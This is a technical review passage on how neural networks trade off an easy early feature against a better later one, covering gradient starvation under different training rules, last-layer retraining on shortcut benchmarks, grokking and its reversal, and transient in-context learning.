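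"On-policy" means the agent learns from actions it chose using its current policy. The extra factor *u* appears because an agent that rarely takes the right action rarely gets the experience it needs to learn that action. For the exceptions at *s* = 6, *u* is about 0.0025, so the supervised factor is roughly 400 times larger than the on-policy one.

Ray interference also requires that learning about one situation undoes learning about another. Schaul and colleagues gave their agent a weight shared between the two situations. In many runs, the agent mastered one situation, got worse at the other, and then spent a long time on a plateau before recovering. Among runs that started with poor performance, about a fifth had a period when performance improved by no more than 0.00001 per unit of training time. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained a separate network for each situation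 or used supervised learning.

They measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two situations' updates, where −1 means the updates are directly opposed. In the shine example, the cosine is −1 when shine is the only feature available, because any change to *s* that helps with ordinary stones hurts with exceptions. Once crystal structure is available at the same scale as shine, the cosine rises to 0 and only the factor *u* still slows learning. If crystal structure enters at a third of the scale of shine, the cosine is −0.8, so both interference and *u* slow learning when the later feature is faint.

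### Exploration and entropy bonuses

Exploration helps because it makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid. Schaul and colleagues showed that replacing 10% of the agent's choices with random ones keeps the learning speed above zero even when *u* is zero. In the shine example, the agent then takes the right action for an exception at least 5% of the time. While shine is the only feature, *s* stops at about 5.0 instead of growing indefinitely, and the later feature's initial pull is 4.4% of what it would be without shine. If the agent acts entirely at random during training, the balance is the same as under supervised learning, with *s* at 2.20 and the pull at 36%.

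These figures assume that the training rule treats random actions as if the policy had chosen them. Some rules correct for this by giving less weight to actions that the policy would rarely take. On average, the correction restores the factor *u*(1 − *u*) and removes the benefit.

An entropy bonus is an extra reward for keeping the choice of action uncertain. If the bonus is 0.2 times the policy's entropy, the best compromise between reward and uncertainty for each stone is a score of 1/0.2 = 5 in favour of the right action. While shine is alone, *s* stops at 4. The later feature's initial pull is only 2.5% of what it would be without shine, so the bonus doesn't prevent starvation. But the agent now has a finite target, and it can reach a score of 5 on both ordinary stones and exceptions only with *c* = 5 and *s* = 0. With a smaller bonus, *s* still ends at 0 but grows larger first. At 0.01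 the limit on *s* would be 80, which is too high to matter in practice.

| Training rule | Weight on shine while it is alone | Initial pull on crystal structure, compared with no shine | Weight on shine in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Settles at 2.20 | 36% | 1.10 |
| Squared error | Settles at 0.80 | 36% | 0 |
| Policy gradient | Keeps growing | 7% at *s* = 4, 1% at *s* = 6 | 1.10 |
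| Policy gradient with an entropy bonus of 0.2 | Settles at 4.0 | 2.5% | 0 |

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy for starvation also works by setting a finite target. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. In the shine example, adding such a penalty to cross-entropy makes the same score best for every stone, and every stone can get that score only if *s* is 0.

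### When the two features always agree

In Turner's mazes, a diamond accompanies every reward. The equivalent here is a training set with no exceptions. The loss then depends only on the sum *c* + *s*, so every update changes the two weights by the same amount, and no error ever causes training to remove shine.

Under cross-entropy or policy gradient, *s* grows without limit while shine is the only feature. Suppose *s* has reached 6 when crystal structure becomes available. Both weights then rise at the same rate, so *s* stays 6 above *c*. When their sum reaches 12, *s* is 9 and *c* is 3, but getting there takes about 200 times as long as *s* took to reach 6. By Soudry and colleagues' result, the two shares eventually approach equality, at the same logarithmic pace. Under squared error, starvation is complete because shine alone reaches the target, so the error is then zero and crystal structure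 never gains any weight.

Weight decay changes this, because it makes the split between the features matter even when the model's outputs are the same. If both features have the same scale, decay shrinks the gap between their weights exponentially, until each contributes half of the output. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the gap halves about every 69 units of training time. If the scales differ, the larger feature needs less weight for the same effect, and the decay penalty is smallest when each feature contributes in proportion to the square of its scale. A feature three times larger than the other then contributes nine tenths of the output, and the other one tenth. Pezeshki and colleagues' formula for a trained network's responses contains the same squared scales.

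If shine has no exceptions, the larger feature ends up contributing most of the output. When crystal structure is larger, weight decay gradually shifts the model towards relying mostly on it, even though the model learned shine first and shine always predicted reward. Some explanations of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to a general solution, similarly compare how much output circuits produce relative to the size of their weights.

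The proportional split assumes that each feature has a single adjustable weight. Gning and Dohmatob's reliable feature instead passes through two weights in sequence, and they note that ordinary weight decay on both acts like a penalty on the absolute size of the weights' product. If both features had this structure and always agreed, the lowest-penalty way to produce a given output would use only the larger one. A later feature only 10% larger than shine would eventually replace it entirely, and a smaller one would never be learned.

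When there are exceptions, weight decay has a mixed effect. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the weights in the cross-entropy example settle at *c* = 2.98 and *s* = 0.85. The weight on shine is lower than 1.10, but its share of the score stays at 22% instead of shrinking towards zero, because decay has stopped *c* from growing. Too much decay can prevent a network from learning the better feature at all. In one of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments, a coefficient of 0.001 was enough to do this when the reliable feature was a hundredth of the scale of the accidental ones.

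### Features that grow while they compete

In all these calculations, the model already has a feature for crystal structure and only has to learn its readout weight. This reasonably fits Turner's story, where self-supervised learning supplies the later concepts. If the model must also learn the feature itself from reward or labels, starvation slows that learning too.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that must learn whether two input bits differ, which neither bit reveals alone. A third bit usually indicates the answer. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, with a share that shrinks as the inputs get longer, the network ends up right on almost all ordinary examples and wrong on almost all exceptions. This happens with an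 amount of data that would be enough to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

With a constant share of exceptions the outcome was different. In their simulations the shortcut's weights grew, overshot and then shrank, and some neurons began to learn the real rule. The shortcut didn't disappear, and separate groups of neurons handled the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar can't yet prove this for a whole network, but they derived a formula for a single idealised neuron. If λ is now the share of exceptions and γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the better feature overtakes the shortcut at about time

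ln(√γ / *w*₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

where *w*₀ is the better feature's initial size. For *w*₀ = 0.01, this gives 13 when a tenth of the examples are exceptions, 59 when a hundredth are, and about 400 when a thousandth are. The initial size matters because the feature grows in proportion to how large it already is.

The early feature can also change during the competition. Qiu and colleagues assumed that the part of the network responsible for it stays intact and well adjusted while the better feature develops, as it did in their experiments. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a case where this assumption failed. In image classifiers trained with large steps on coloured digits, neurons that mainly responded to the misleading colour had often stopped doing so by the end of training. Single large updates, presumably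 caused by mistakes on the exceptions, reset how much a neuron relied on colour.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. The calculations above use plain gradient descent, but much modern training uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On the kind of data Qiu and colleagues designed, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam made more use of the better feature than those trained with plain gradient descent. The early feature was also harder to recover from the final layer of the Adam-trained networks, so Adam had done more than reduce the weight on an intact feature.

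A model with fixed features can't represent that second effect. When *s* reaches 0, shine is unused but still there, and nothing in the equations could erase it. Shine also couldn't become part of crystal structure, because the two features enter the score separately and the model has no earlier layer where one could help compute the other.

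## Experiments with an easy feature and a better one

Unlike the fixed-feature models above, a real network learns its features, so an early feature could fade once a better one is available. Most experiments on this use classifiers that can learn a shortcut, a feature that usually gives the right label in training but fails elsewhere.

### Two features made of bits

Qiu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, training networks on strings of bits, each +1 or −1. The reliable feature is a function of some of the bits and always equals the label. The easy feature is a simpler function of other bits and agrees with the label in a share of examples that the researchers varied. The remaining bits are noise.

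The experiments used two kinds of function. A parity is the product of its bits, so flipping any one bit reverses the answer, and knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict it. In the main parity experiment, the easy feature was the product of 4 bits and the reliable feature was the product of 10. A staircase function is the sign of a sum such as *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, in which learning each term makes the next one easier to learn. In the staircase experiment, the easy feature used 7 bits and the reliable one used 14. The networks had two layers and 100 hidden neurons, and they saw fresh examples throughout training, so they couldn't succeed by memorising.

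The researchers used two measures. To see which feature each network's output follows, they tested the network on balanced data, in which the two features agree only half the time, and calculated the correlation between its answers and each feature. A network that always answers correctly scores 1 for the reliable feature and 0 for the easy one. For the second measure, they replaced the last layer with a new one, called a probe, and trained it to report one of the features from the hidden neurons' activations. Because the data are balanced, the probe can't score well on one feature by reporting the other.

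When the features agreed in 90% of training examples, the network's output in the parity task followed the easy feature at first and later switched to the reliable one. After the switch, a new last layer could still recover the easy feature, even after much more training and with a penalty on large weights. The network's own last layer also kept its weights on the easy feature. The first measure can't detect this, since it falls to 0 for the easy feature as soon as all the answers are right. So the network apparently still used the easy feature weakly, as expected from the loss function, although the evidence comes from the weights and not from an ablation.

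When the easy feature was right about 60% of the time, both the probe's score and the weights on that feature declined as the network learned the reliable one. But such a feature is only slightly better than guessing. An early feature that an agent had used to get steady reward would probably be closer to the 90% case.

The network took longer to learn the reliable feature when the easy feature was simpler or agreement was higher. The delay was small until agreement reached about 80% and then grew sharply, though the network eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly even at 99%. An agent trained by reward might not, because it would rarely try the right action on an exception. Both features were available from the first training step, and the reliable one came later only because it took longer to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when self-supervised learning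 supplies a better feature to an agent whose readout has already settled.

### Separate neurons

Different neurons learned the two features. Those that learned the easy feature early continued to respond mainly to its bits. The neurons that later learned the reliable feature had not surged towards the easy one early on. The neurons in a four-layer network divided in the same way, and in each layer those for the reliable feature relied mostly on the reliable-feature neurons in the layer below.

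Qiu and colleagues proved, for an idealised network, that once other neurons handle the reliable bits, a neuron dominated by the easy bits receives no training signal to learn the reliable ones too. Such neurons take up capacity, so a very small network might never learn the reliable feature.

The early feature had little chance to become part of the later one in these data, because the two use different bits and neither helps compute the other. Shine and crystal structure are less independent, since a stone's structure helps determine how it reflects light. The experiment's design could partly explain why the two features ended up in different neurons.

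### Retraining the last layer

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the better feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second explanation is often right. Waterbirds, one of the datasets they used, consists of photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds, and 95% of the training birds appear on a background that matches their type. The usual measure of reliance on the shortcut is accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

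An ordinary network scored 73.8% on the worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background scored 94% on the grey pictures, but only 38.4% on the original ones. The network's score for a picture was roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background, like the sum of shine and crystal structure in the earlier equations.

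They then kept all of a trained network except its last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. The worst group's accuracy rose on all four of their benchmarks:

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: is it a landbird or a waterbird? | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: is the person blond? | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
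| CivilComments: is the comment toxic? | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary examples fell at the same time, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. The shortcut had been helping with these examples, so more training on them would probably not remove it.

Retraining the last layer changes how much the features influence the output but not the features themselves, so any shortcut that was decodable before is still decodable afterwards. Qiu and colleagues measured this change in influence in their parity task. The last-layer weights originally averaged 1.53 for the reliable feature's neurons and 0.97 for the easy feature's. After retraining on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data left the easy feature with 0.16, which suggests that its original weight was larger than the task required. However, they used a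 strong penalty that favours sparse weights, and such a penalty tends to drop the weaker of two overlapping features whatever happened earlier in training.

### Where the better feature came from

Retraining the last layer can reveal a feature that the network had before it saw the task. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted only a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds data. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. With a larger pretrained network, the accuracies were almost equal, at 94% and 94.3%.

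So in Waterbirds, the better feature is mostly present before the shortcut gains influence. This reverses the order in the diamond example, but it shows that a readout can weight a shortcut heavily when a better feature is already available. The same could happen to an agent that learned about crystal structure through prediction before its first reward.

To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on Dominoes, pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. In one version, the digit always matched the label, and the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the bottom image accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but was less reliable at telling cars from trucks. So a network can learn the better feature even when the shortcut predicts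 every training label, unless the better feature is much harder to learn.

Izmailov and colleagues then examined a training method that tries to prevent reliance on shortcuts by focusing on the group where the network does worst. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 90.6%. But retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network gave 91.1%, and doing the same to the best networks trained with the special method did not improve them. The method had apparently worked mainly by changing the last layer. Stronger weight decay also reduced reliance on shortcuts on some datasets without producing better features.

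A new last layer doesn't always remove the shortcut's influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it only partly reduced the preference for texture over shape in image recognition. Retraining the last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised the share of choices based on shape from 21.4% to 34%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%, so the preference for texture didn't depend only on the last layer's weights.

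### Does the shortcut survive in image classifiers?

Qiu and colleagues repeated parts of their study on images. In Dominoes, a new last layer could still recover the digit perfectly after training. An easier shortcut also slowed the network's learning of the harder image. The digit had much less effect on networks that started from pretrained weights.

To test whether the features used separate neurons, they also trained a new last layer for each feature and counted the neurons it weighted heavily. In Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. The overlap was 5 neurons in Dominoes and 12 in CelebA. The last hidden layer of this type of network has 2,048 units, so random sets of the same sizes would share about 5 neurons in Waterbirds, 3 in Dominoes and 10 in CelebA. The small overlaps are therefore consistent with two features spread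 over the layer independently of each other, and are not strong evidence of separation. A last layer could still reduce the weight on one feature without greatly disturbing the other, as last-layer retraining requires.

Izmailov and colleagues measured whether the shortcut became easier or harder to decode as pretrained networks learned each task. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many of the networks. There was no consistent trend for the backgrounds in Waterbirds or the regions of the world in a set of satellite photographs. So the easy feature persists in some image data, but it can also be partly lost, as it was on CelebA even though 94% of the people labelled blond were women, which made gender a useful guide to the label.

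The two text tasks are harder to interpret, as Qiu and colleagues point out, because the shortcut is part of the meaning. Deleting "never" from a sentence can change whether it contradicts another one. A network that still responds to negation after learning the task properly might be using negation as part of the better feature. The early feature would then have been absorbed, in the sense used earlier, and probing for negation wouldn't show whether it had been absorbed or was a leftover shortcut.

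### Features that training suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen found cases in which the better feature was missing altogether. They gave networks strings of 32 bits. Sixteen of the bits carried an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other 16 carried a harder one that required several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

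A probe could reliably detect the hard feature only in networks whose answers depended on it. In the other networks, a new last layer would have had no better feature to use. The networks were trained on just 256 examples, which may have been too few for them to learn the hard feature. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that networks learn the better feature in many practical problems.

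Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label, so high decodability late in training doesn't show that a very simple feature persisted because it was useful earlier. The parity result is more convincing because a linear classifier can't compute the product of four bits from the bits themselves. A probe that recovers the product from the hidden neurons is probably decoding something the network learned during training.

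Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which one property, such as shape, determined the label and another, such as colour, matched it in a varying share of examples. After training, the second property was usually no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder. It became slightly easier to decode only when it matched the first in 90% of examples, which fits the contrast that Qiu and colleagues found between 90% and 60% agreement. But Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, so their results can't distinguish a feature that grew and then faded from one that the network never used.

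### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that an easy feature can persist after a network learns a better one, but they also show that this depends on how the network is trained. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations where the shortcut survived, more of the ten neurons learned the reliable feature as exceptions to the shortcut became more common.

*The Rich and the Simple* reported much more forgetting. It used bit strings in which one bit agreed with the label 90% of the time and a staircase function of eight other bits always agreed with it. The networks had three layers and a width of only 20. The table gives the range of average scores across four ways of initializing the weights. A score of 1 means perfect recovery by a new last layer.

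| Training rule | Easy feature at the end | Reliable feature at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on small batches | 0.49 to 0.95 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| Adam | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

With Adam, the networks learned the easy feature early and then lost most of it as they learned the reliable one. This is close to erasure, whereas Qiu and colleagues found persistence at the same level of agreement. Part of the difference could be that the Adam networks had learned the reliable feature more thoroughly. When *The Rich and the Simple* compared the two rules at similar training losses, the easy feature was still less decodable under Adam (0.36 to 0.42) than under the other rule (0.54 to 0.95), but the Adam networks had also learned the reliable feature better.

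Adam doesn't always erase the easy feature. When Qiu and colleagues used it on Dominoes, the digit stayed perfectly decodable. Their image network had about a hundred times as many units in its last hidden layer, so it had far more room for a feature that was no longer useful. Width may therefore matter as much as the optimiser, though no experiment here varied the two separately. Step size matters too, as the unstable colour neurons in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* showed.

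These are all small networks by current standards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features through the training of language models with up to 410 million parameters, but it doesn't pair an easy feature with a better one for the same job. Izmailov and colleagues' experiments with pretrained image classifiers are closer to such a test, and they gave mixed results on whether the shortcut fades.

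A feature can return even after researchers deliberately remove it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a linear model after the direction that carries a shortcut is deleted. Further training first improves the model quickly, mostly through the better features, while starting to rebuild the shortcut. A slower phase then moves weight back to the shortcut. If the correlation between the shortcut and the better feature is *ρ*, the second phase is (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) times slower than the first. For two features that agree nine times in ten, *ρ* is 0.8 and the second phase is nine times slower. A short training run could therefore end before the shortcut regains much influence, even though a longer run on the same data would restore it.

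## Early solutions that are later displaced

The shortcuts in these experiments rarely vanished completely, partly because they still helped with ordinary examples. But some networks do replace their first solution almost entirely. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network memorises the training examples and then, after a delay, jumps to a rule that also handles new ones. The memorised solution makes no mistakes in training, so mistakes can't explain why it is replaced. Relying on shine also makes no mistakes when every shiny object in training is a diamond.

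### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network solved its task after the switch. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, much as a clock does with 12. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

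The network's final method turns addition into rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. To score a possible answer *c*, it rotates back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of what remains. With several circles, the score is roughly

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113).

When *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. On any single circle, some wrong answers have cosines within 0.2% of 1. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so a wrong answer with a cosine near 1 on one circle had lower cosines on others.

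Once they knew the method, the researchers could follow it separately from the memorised solution. They split the network's output into waves of different frequencies. The restricted loss keeps only the waves that the circle method uses, so it measures how well that method works alone. The excluded loss removes the five key frequencies and measures how well the rest of the network still answers the training pairs. Together the two losses revealed three phases:

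| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circle method was therefore developing for about 8,000 epochs before the network's results on new pairs improved. During that time, the memorised solution was already losing influence over the training pairs, as the rising excluded loss shows, but the circle method compensated and the overall training loss hardly changed. On new pairs, the remains of the memorised solution apparently still interfered with the right answer. When weight decay removed these remains, accuracy on new pairs jumped and the total size of the weights fell sharply.

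By the end of training, the memorised solution no longer improved the network's predictions. Removing nearly everything except the key frequencies from the output lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the circle method's directions from the last hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. The memorised solution was close to erased, but both tests measure only what affects the output, so a probe might still have found traces of which pairs the network had trained on.

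The delay also occurred only when training data was limited. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs learned the general method at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't learned it after 40,000 epochs.

### Why the cheaper circuit wins

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch by differences in efficiency, meaning how much output a circuit produces from weights of a given size. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one method. Even when every training answer is right, larger weights lower the cross-entropy loss but raise the weight decay penalty. If one circuit produces the same scores from smaller weights, training can reduce the sum of the two by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. On this account, grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but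 slower to learn.

They illustrated this with a simplified model. Let the general circuit contribute *g* to the right answer's score and the memorising circuit contribute *m*, and let *P* and *Q* be the sizes of the weights that each needs for one unit of score. Doubling all the weights in a circuit with *κ* layers multiplies its output by 2 to the power *κ*. If the circuits use separate weights, the decay penalty is then proportional to

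*P*² *g*^(2/*κ*) + *Q*² *m*^(2/*κ*).

For a fixed total score and *κ* below 2, minimising this penalty gives

*g*/*m* = (*Q*/*P*)^(2*κ*/(2 − *κ*)).

If the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the other circuit's, it keeps a fifth of the score when *κ* is 1, as in the earlier two-feature model. It keeps a ninth when *κ* is 1.2. When *κ* is 2 or more, the arrangement with the smallest weight penalty gives it none of the score. So an inefficient early solution may shrink or vanish, depending on how its output grows with its weights.

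The general circuit is more efficient when there is enough data, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas the circle method handles a new pair without any change. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that the general circuit produced nearly all the output. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones didn't.

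### Going back when the data shrink

If memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, there should be a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. A network that has already learned the general method should revert to memorising if it is trained further on a dataset smaller than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they called ungrokking, before looking for it.

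They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks had learned addition perfectly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. The subsets contained no new pairs, and the general method still answered every pair correctly. But on the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On subsets of around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at about 70% accuracy on the other pairs. The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, which the theory also predicted, since stronger decay penalizes both circuits more. The same pattern appeared in many of the other tasks they tried.

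Near the critical size, a network can also end with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at partial accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%. Another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then jumped to 100% as its weights suddenly shrank. The researchers suspect that this network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, which would mean that a solution that displaces an earlier one can later be displaced too.

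The network's training history also mattered. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, while one that had already learned the general method kept that accuracy with fewer than half as many. The relative efficiency of the circuits determines the direction of change, but an existing circuit can persist on data that would not have been enough to produce it.

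### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account relies on weight decay and that grokking sometimes happens without it. In most experiments, decay makes a large difference. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalise with a decay coefficient of 1 and about 98,000 with 0.1, and never generalised without decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used a network of only 12,000 parameters, 20% of runs generalised without decay, 90% with a coefficient of 0.1, and none with a coefficient of 1, which was too strong for the network to learn anything.

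Rounding errors explain part of this. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network has memorised its data, most of each update scales up its scores. The scores eventually become so extreme that the computer rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1. The part of the training signal that would raise the right answer's score is then exactly zero, and learning stops before the general method can develop. When the researchers replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly, their networks generalised without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. So the general method can replace memorisation without the weights shrinking, and weight decay may sometimes help just by preventing the training signal from falling to zero.

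Another explanation concerns the size of each update relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the effective learning rate. As weights grow, the same update changes a network's features less. When the researchers periodically rescaled a network's weights to their original size, it generalised quickly and consistently without the strong weight decay that other networks required. They could also trigger grokking after several hundred thousand steps by raising the learning rate. However, in a network with normalisation layers, which rescale its activations, large relative updates weren't enough by themselves. The features changed but didn't settle on the general solution until the researchers also reduced the scale of the inputs to the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select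 which positions in the input to draw information from.

Without weight decay, the replacement may not last. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on a small, fixed set of handwritten digits for about 10 million steps. Its accuracy on new digits peaked at around 1 million steps and later collapsed, although training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay reduced the collapse. They saw a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't predict these collapses, because the data never shrank and there was no weight decay to favour one circuit over the other.

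### In-context learning that fades

In grokking, a general solution replaces memorisation, but the opposite can also happen. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this ability can disappear while the training loss is still falling. Researchers had generally assumed that the ability persists once a model acquires it.

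Researchers gave a 12-layer transformer sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight images always showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. The 1,600 characters also kept the same labels throughout training, so the model could memorise them. Either strategy could give every correct answer. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers tested the model on sequences with the characters randomly relabelled as 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless.

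In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a model first learned to use the examples in its input, then gradually lost this ability as it memorised the labels. They continued most runs to 50 million training steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before the ability peaked. Making the model deeper didn't reliably prevent the loss, and the ability also faded when they replaced the images with word representations from a language model. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorise. It also faded more slowly when the model's internal representations had more dimensions, which suggests that the two strategies were competing for capacity.

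A penalty on large weights preserved the early strategy of copying from the context, at least for the length of training, and memorisation appeared and then faded instead. This looks like the reverse of grokking, but Varma and colleagues pointed out that the same explanation fits. Copying from the context is a general method, so with enough data it needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels. The penalty therefore favours copying, whether the network learned it first or last.

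The early strategy faded even without such a penalty, although it already solved the task. Singh and colleagues suggested that this happens because matching one image to another is never perfectly precise, so memorised labels can eventually achieve a slightly lower loss. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead argues that training moves towards the memorising solution from the start, and that the early, general solution is approximately what a model computes when it has learned only the simplest terms of the memorising one. On this view, the early solution is an incomplete version of the later one rather than a competing solution.

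### A successor built from old parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a smaller model to see what replaced the early strategy. The model was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Each training sequence had two labelled images and a third to label, drawn from 12,800 classes of characters. One of the labelled images always came from the same class as the third.

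The early strategy needs both layers. Heads in the first layer attach information about each image to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer, called induction heads, then find a label whose attached information matches the new image and copy that label to the output.

The later strategy was a hybrid. The model learned which label belongs to each character, but it could use that knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence, the model followed the swapped labels early in training and later chose the label it had learned. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance gradually shifted from the earlier strategy to the later one.

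The second layer hardly changed during this transition, and its heads still found a label and copied it to the output. The first layer's heads stopped attending to the preceding image and instead attended to their own position, so the second layer selected a label by its learned link to the character. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the second layer in saved checkpoints with the one from the end of training. For checkpoints after the earliest phase, the modified model behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoint. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and let the second layer change as it had in training, the behaviour stopped changing.

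The shared parts also helped the early strategy form. On data that only the early strategy could solve, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer from a model that had finished training on the original data. They then trained a model on data that only the later strategy could solve, and gave new models copies of its second layer saved at different stages of training. Copies saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences helped a new model learn the early strategy, but those saved before or after that didn't. Once the later strategy had fully formed, further training on the original data didn't bring the early one back.

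Singh and colleagues captured this in a small mathematical model. Let *E*₁ be the error of the early strategy and *E*₂ the error of the later one, and let *a* and *d* be the parts that belong only to the early and the later strategy. Both strategies also use the same shared parts. The loss is

*L* = (*E*₁ + *μ*) *E*₂ + *α* ‖*a*‖² ‖*d*‖²,

where *μ* is a small shortfall that remains even when the early strategy is perfect, and *α* sets how strongly the separate parts compete. If *μ* is zero, a perfect early strategy brings the first term to zero, and nothing is left to train the later one. This is the same complete starvation that squared error produces when two features always agree. If *μ* is positive, training continues until *E*₂ reaches zero, and the competition term then drives *a* to zero. Displacement in this model needs both terms. With *μ* positive but *α* at zero, the later strategy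 would form and the early one could stay where it was.

The researchers used this model to choose a change to the training data that would make the early strategy last. They made the matching image in the context identical to the image the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character, which made matching easier and should remove the shortfall. The early strategy then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. Being learned first and quickly had not been enough to preserve the strategy on the original data, but it lasted when it was also as good as its rival in the long run.

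### Larger language models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides the best evidence for a similar change in language models. The study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared earlier in training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost much of that behaviour as the new one developed, but no heads changed in the other direction.

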